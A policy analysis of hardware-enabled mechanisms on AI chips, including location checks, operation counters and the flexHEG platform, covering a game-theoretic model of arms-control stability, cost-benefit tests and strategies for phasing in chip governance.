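Sampling therefore protects well against evasion of a training limit, which takes thousands of altered devices, but hardly at all against model theft, which may take only one. At $25,000 a chip, destroying one in 1,000 adds about $25 to the cost of each of the others, so the parties could afford to sample more. But the estimate of protection assumes that the tests recognise every altered device. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sample to save money. If inspectors imaged a tenth of it, their chance of catching 1,000 devices with a flaw that only imaging reveals would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

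### Would an agreement last?

To accept the device, a state must also expect its rival to keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two major powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead. Once the other notices a violation, both race without limits.

They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Winning the race is worth *U*(*W*), while losing it is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If *r* is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to defect wins a race that does not, neither side gains by defecting as long as

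*U*(*W*) × (1 − *r*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. They base the risk figure partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Under these assumptions, the agreement holds unless a defector's chance of winning is above 74 per cent. They think flexHEG could detect violations quickly enough that a defector would be very unlikely to have that good a chance.

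If the risk is high enough, defection does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*(*W*), which is a mistake. Setting *q* to 1 in their own condition gives

*r* > 1 − 1/*U*(*W*)

The two expressions agree only when *U*(*W*) is 2. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent and the printed one is 67, so cooperation is safer than the printed version implies. If winning is worth 3, the correct threshold is 67 per cent and the printed one is 33. In that second case, at a risk of 40 per cent, the agreement would be stable under the printed version whatever a defector's odds of winning, although a defector with a better than 56 per cent chance would gain by breaking it.

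| Value of winning, *U*(*W*) | Risk of catastrophe, *r* | Agreement holds if a defector's odds are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The last row is a serious problem for the model's optimistic reading. Two equally matched states would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a race, so if the limit is below 50 per cent, the agreement fails even when detection is instant. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the limit falls below 50 per cent once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation. Aarne and Petrie say this ratio would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that and near indifference to further gains, and the result depends heavily on this choice.

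The state that is ahead may also be reluctant to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, which is 1.08, slightly more than an equal agreement is worth. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 per cent, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to it.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would be less stable if devices enforced its rules than if they only verified compliance. Enforcement makes the rules harder to break, but one side may still find a way around the mechanism. If the devices only verify, the other side can abandon its own limits as soon as it detects the violation, so the defector's odds stay near 50 per cent. If the devices enforce the rules, the other side is still bound by them and may need a long time to free its own chips. A flaw in the firmware could release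 one side's entire stock of chips at once, and Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might stop a state from signing.

This argument is persuasive only if a secret, large-scale bypass is reasonably likely. Under enforced rules, a state that has not found one can defect only by building new chips without the device, which would give others time to react. If the rules can be bypassed only by tampering with chips one by one, the defector's lead would also grow slowly. The model compares what happens after a defection but not how often each design would prevent one.

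A weakness of verification is that an agreement can collapse very quickly. Both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could switch to forbidden work on the same day. In the model, states are more reluctant to start a race because it would be more dangerous, but that danger would also make a breakdown more harmful. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the agreement, before anyone could respond. In April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

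The model also has no term for the secrets that verification might expose, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman put first. A leak of training methods would improve the other side's odds in a race. With a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10 per cent, an agreement is stable when a defector's odds are 60 per cent. If leaks from the verification device raised those odds to 75 per cent, breaking the agreement would become worthwhile.

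## Which design suits which objective, and which should be built first?

A device that is worth its cost for one objective can be needlessly provocative for another. Three objectives illustrate most of the differences: finding smuggled chips, verifying a cap on training computation agreed by two states, and preparing for an agreement that has not been drafted.

| Job | Least capable mechanism that does it | What a platform would add | Main risk |
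|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting smuggled chips | A delay check, a register of where each chip belongs, and follow-up visits | Evidence about how the chip is used | A forbidden customer rents a chip that never moves |
| Verifying a two-state training cap | An operation counter that reports but cannot halt the chip | Repairs to the counting method, and conditions other than size | Training on chips that carry no counter |
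| Preparing for unknown terms | A programmable base that proves claims | The job already needs one; the optional extra is enforcement | Owners reject a device with no stated purpose |

### Finding smuggled chips

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips sat in a Malaysian data centre for a time, where inspectors could see them, and then went to China. An inspector who visited before they left would have found every chip in place. If each chip had been required to respond to a nearby landmark server once a day, the responses would have stopped, or taken too long, soon after the chips left.

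For this, the chip needs only an identity key and enough code to sign a reply. Off the chip, somebody keeps the register, and somebody visits when a reply goes missing. Visits alone need no mechanism and would satisfy the Chip Security Act. But Rehman points out that the March text requires only "periodic" audits. She wants them to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

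A platform could add evidence about how chips are used. Petrie and colleagues suggest that attestation could show that a set of chips had served only the purpose its owner reported. This would help a little when a customer in China rents a chip in Malaysia. However, a guarantee processor monitors computations and can't identify the customer behind them, and a cloud company's account records are usually a better guide to who is paying. If smuggling is the only concern, a platform seems poor value.

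### Verifying a cap between two states

A fixed set of permitted neighbours limits how fast a cluster can work but not how long it can run, so it caps the size of a training run only indirectly. At 40 per cent efficiency, about 8,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in a year. To guarantee a cap of 10^26 operations over a four-year life, each set could include only about 2,000 chips. A legal training run using half the permitted operations would then take two years.

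A counter fits the agreement better. CNAS's December 2024 paper describes one that would record elapsed time, arithmetic operations, power use and data sent to memory, so that an owner could prove general facts about a workload without handing over code or data. High-end chips already contain much of the necessary circuitry, but they cannot yet protect it from an attacker with physical access, and a state has unlimited physical access to its own data centres. The counter would therefore need a casing that reveals tampering. It would also need a way to follow a training run across servers, which flexHEG devices would do by exchanging authenticated messages.

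So even the least capable mechanism for this job includes much of a platform's hardware. Making the counter programmable might add little to the price of the parts. The greater difficulty would be maintaining trust, because each state would have to examine every new version of the code running in both countries.

In return, the parties could repair the counting method when a developer found a way around it, and could add conditions unrelated to size, such as a test of the finished model's capabilities. One extension would not require a platform. Petrie suggests that his embedded off-switch could require cryptographic approval from several independent bodies before a chip runs. Two states could use this to approve large clusters jointly, if both would tolerate an off-switch.

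A counter covers only the chip that carries it. A flexHEG could prove that nobody had trained an oversized model on a particular set of devices, but the other state would still worry about devices outside that set. Petrie and colleagues would start with the data centres of leading developers, then extend the system to others in case a developer was running a secret side project. They would also monitor chip factories and register all powerful AI chips. For a two-state cap, these measures probably matter at least as much as the choice between a fixed and a programmable counter.

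### Preparing for terms nobody knows

Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues argue that a widely installed platform could handle new problems without a new treaty for each. A narrow device could support an agreement whose terms aren't yet known only if it happened to have the functions that agreement required.

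The minimum platform for this job would need a device key, a general-purpose processor, a secure casing, and access to both the accelerator's memory and its network traffic, but it would not need to halt anything. A version that could enforce limits could also hold a state to its commitments after it changed its mind, at least until that state built enough chips without the device.

The alternative is to keep a tested design ready without installing it yet. Petrie and colleagues think that even a few prototypes would let two states practise verification together, for example by evaluating a model without exposing it. Waiting to install it would be much cheaper and would give chip owners nothing to object to. But a new built-in mechanism would take several years to reach most frontier chips, so this option suits a government that expects plenty of warning.

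Installing the base early also has a political drawback. Owners who accept a device for purposes to be decided later can't object when it starts doing something new, as they could if they had accepted only a location check.

### An illustrative test

A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, and nobody should use its output as an estimate. A platform is worth its extra cost and risk when

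*p* × *s* × *V* > *C* + *R*

where *p* is the chance that a new objective appears during the chips' working life, *s* is the chance that the installed hardware can serve it, and *V* is the value of serving it. *C* is the platform's extra cost compared with a narrow mechanism, and *R* is the expected loss from its extra risks.

Suppose a government is considering a million chips at $25,000 each, or $25 billion in total. The platform adds 5 per cent to the price, so *C* is $1.25 billion. Its added complexity brings a 2 per cent chance of a failure that costs as much as all the chips, so *R* is $0.5 billion. The chance of a new objective is 40 per cent, the chance that the hardware can serve it is 50 per cent, and serving it is worth $12 billion. The left side is 0.4 × 0.5 × $12 billion, or $2.4 billion, and the right side is *C* + *R*, or $1.75 billion, so the platform is worthwhile.

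| Assumption | Assumed value | Result reverses when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new objective | 40% | Below 29% |
| Chance the hardware can serve it | 50% | Below 36% |
| Value of serving it | $12 billion | Below $8.75 billion |
| Extra cost per chip | 5% | Above 7.6% |
| Chance of a very costly failure | 2% | Above 4.6% |

The 50 per cent chance that the hardware can serve the new objective is probably the weakest of these assumptions. Designers have to choose the sensors before they know the objective, and a buyer trying to save money will want fewer of them. If the chance is only 30 per cent, the left side falls to $1.44 billion and the platform is no longer worth buying.

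The value is also easy to overstate, because it should include only what the platform achieves beyond the alternatives. If inspections and network taps could provide a third of the $12 billion without it, the remaining $8 billion would be too little to justify the platform. A higher cost could also reverse the result. Aarne and Petrie estimate that the version with a separate processor from each rival bloc would add perhaps 10 per cent of the price. That version fails the test on these numbers, although it might be worth more because rivals could trust it.

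Anyone who thinks the platform might prevent a catastrophe can set *V* so high that no other number matters. They should also count the harm if an enemy switched off every chip during a war. When both values are enormous, the result of the test depends mostly on the opinions used to estimate them.

For smuggling alone, none of this arises. There is no new objective, so the left side is zero.

### Where advocates would start

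Early proposals often put operating licences first. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department requested ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from export controls. RAND's January 2024 paper, whose title refers to such exemptions, proposed licensing and the fixed set. CNAS wanted to use firmware updates to introduce licences early on exported chips, and in April 2024 *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* offered a minimal design for the same purpose.

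By December 2024 CNAS had changed the order. It recommended that policymakers identify mechanisms they could introduce immediately, such as country-level location checks, and fund research into the rest. Licences and limits on communication between chips could follow. Events since then have favoured this order. Nvidia has made a monitoring tool compulsory for some customers but rejects kill switches. Location checks are easier to build and less threatening to the customer.

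The two CNAS papers also differ in what they would phase in. The December paper would add functions one at a time. The January report would start with a flexible security module and strengthen its physical protection in steps. Chips would first reveal tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later, they would resist it well enough to make visits less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years.

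To get companies to do this work, CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments", modelled on government promises to buy a vaccine if somebody develops one. The Commerce Department would promise access to foreign markets in return for specified security features. It might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to treat lower-risk customers in China more leniently. In a simpler example from the December paper, officials would normally approve sales to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam if the chips had secure location checks, and normally refuse them otherwise. Rebuilding.tech proposed a similar bargain for less trusted destinations. A buyer there could import a small number of ordinary chips, or up to 1,700 in total if the additional ones had a "High Security" certificate.

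These incentives would cost the government little money, but they depend on companies believing its promises. That is difficult when a manufacturer might spend four years on a security feature and the AI Diffusion Framework lasted only four months. The problem is smallest for location checks because they need little new engineering.

Petrie and colleagues imagine a path to flexHEG that starts with features customers already want. Companies buy confidential computing to protect their models, and a custom network controller acts as the guarantee processor for a server. Physical protection may consist only of locks, seals, sensors and cameras. Governments require the system abroad only after it has proved reliable, and later use it as a stopgap for an international agreement while they draw up a jointly approved replacement. The platform is general-purpose from an early stage on this path, but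 at first its security is modest and one country controls it.

The Institute for Progress would put public research before any requirement. It argues that chip companies lack the right mix of skills and incentives, and that scattered academic grants would be too slow. Its proposed three-year programme could have several teams compete, as in the DARPA model, or use a single non-profit research organisation created for the task. It compares verification to the odometer, which made used-car buyers less wary by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled. The comparison is a better argument for verification than for flexibility, because an odometer does one fixed job.

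Not all funders are convinced that general-purpose platforms should be built first. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* suggests that narrowly tailored mechanisms might be more desirable. These are also unfinished, and O'Gara and colleagues used an interdisciplinary workshop to identify open questions about implementing them.

Some of this disagreement disappears when research is considered separately from requirements. A government can easily afford to study a programmable platform while introducing location checks, since the Institute for Progress's $30 million would buy only about 1,200 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia developed its monitoring tool without a public programme, which suggests that public money would do more for research on general-purpose platforms. A government only has to choose between the two designs when it tells manufacturers what to include in the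 next generation of chips.

### Several narrow devices

One mixed strategy is to install several purpose-bound mechanisms together. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, so a government would have many to choose from. It could combine a location check with an operation counter, and add a fixed set for buyers it trusts less. Each mechanism would be easier to examine than a programmable platform, and another state could accept the counter while refusing the fixed set.

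*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports such layering. Regulators of aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices rely on several independent safeguards, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. The paper treats flexHEG as only one layer.

Layers provide backup only if they guard against the same thing. A location check, for example, cannot do the work of a broken operation counter. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of defeating each of three devices, and all three would detect the same violation, the chance of defeating them all is 0.1 per cent. If each device has a different job, the chance that at least one job fails is about 27 per cent.

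The devices may not be independent either. If one company signs the firmware for all three and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing its signing key, the chance of defeating three overlapping safeguards rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. CNAS notes that a tamper-resistant meter would strengthen both location checks and offline licences. If they shared a meter, a flaw in it could weaken both. Separate devices need separate keys and, ideally, separate makers, which removes some of the savings from keeping them simple.

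This strategy suits a government that can already list its objectives, even if it wants to catch smugglers and verify a cap at the same time. It does little for an agreement whose terms are unknown.

### A programmable base with one function

The other mixed strategy is to ship general-purpose hardware that initially does one job, such as counting operations. Updates would be optional, and the guarantee processor would be unable to halt the accelerator. If the parties later wanted to verify how developers tested their models, they could publish new code, and each owner could decide whether to install it.

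A casing that disables the chip when somebody breaks in need not undermine this arrangement. Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. A chip could therefore destroy itself during a physical attack without giving a government a way to shut it down remotely.

The strategy changes the worked example in two ways. Owners may refuse the update, so the expected benefit must be multiplied by the chance that enough of them install it. If that chance is 70 per cent, the expected benefit falls from $2.4 billion to $1.68 billion, just below the $1.75 billion needed. But a device that cannot accept forced rules or halt a chip is less dangerous. If this halves the chance of a very costly failure, the cost and risk together fall to $1.5 billion, and the base is worthwhile again.

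Security patches are harder to deliver on a voluntary base than under offline licensing. CNAS lists forced patching as a benefit of offline licensing, because owners must keep updating the chip to keep using it. On a voluntary base, refusing proofs from outdated versions would put pressure only on owners who still want to prove something.

Buyers would also pay for equipment that does nothing at first. A chip owner who discovers an unused connection to the accelerator's memory will reasonably ask what it is for. The supplier could publish the design and explain it in advance, but it would have to admit that nobody has chosen the connection's purposes yet.

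### Does a narrow start build trust?

Supporters of a gradual approach expect that using a modest mechanism will build trust before anyone asks for a stronger one. Petrie and colleagues think early commercial use would show how secure and reliable the design is and let engineers fix major flaws. CNAS recommends public prizes for finding weaknesses, and would use mechanisms in more hostile settings as they improve.

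Running location checks for a few years should build trust in the equipment. It would show whether identity keys stay secret and how often compliant chips fail to reply. It would reveal much less about whether a guarantee processor can handle a rival's model without leaking it, because location checks do not access the model.

Trust in the people behind the equipment is harder to build, and several advocates have given sceptical foreign buyers grounds for doubt by publishing plans for wider controls. CNAS's January 2024 report noted that once governments had mandated the features, they "need not be used immediately" and would allow rapid responses to new threats. Its December paper describes location checks as something officials could later extend with licences. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), a talk published on 31 May 2025, the same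 month lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, combined location-proving circuits with time-limited licences and international licensing of GPUs.

That does not prove that governments will carry out the plan. Advocates often describe later stages that never arrive, and the drafts of the Chip Security Act became looser. An openly stated plan is also easier to oppose than a hidden one. CNAS warns against repeating the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that was supposedly meant to improve security but contained a back door for officials. Starting with fewer customers could not have repaired the chip's reputation, because people objected to what it could do.

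For AI chips too, starting with a narrow mechanism is reassuring if the hardware cannot support wider uses, or if a law clearly forbids them. If a software update could turn the location check into an operating licence, a clean record shows only that nobody has made that change yet.

China may care more about the device's origin than its first function. Petrie and colleagues accept that equipment built for American export controls would not be fully trustworthy internationally, because no other country would have supervised its production. They suggest relying on it only until the parties have something better. Chinese officials might refuse even that, because the device would first have been used to keep chips away from Chinese companies. The United States can reasonably start with location checks for its own export controls, but it should not expect them to make Beijing trust a system for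 verifying a training cap. A joint project on an operation counter, begun early and kept separate from export enforcement, would be more likely to earn that trust.
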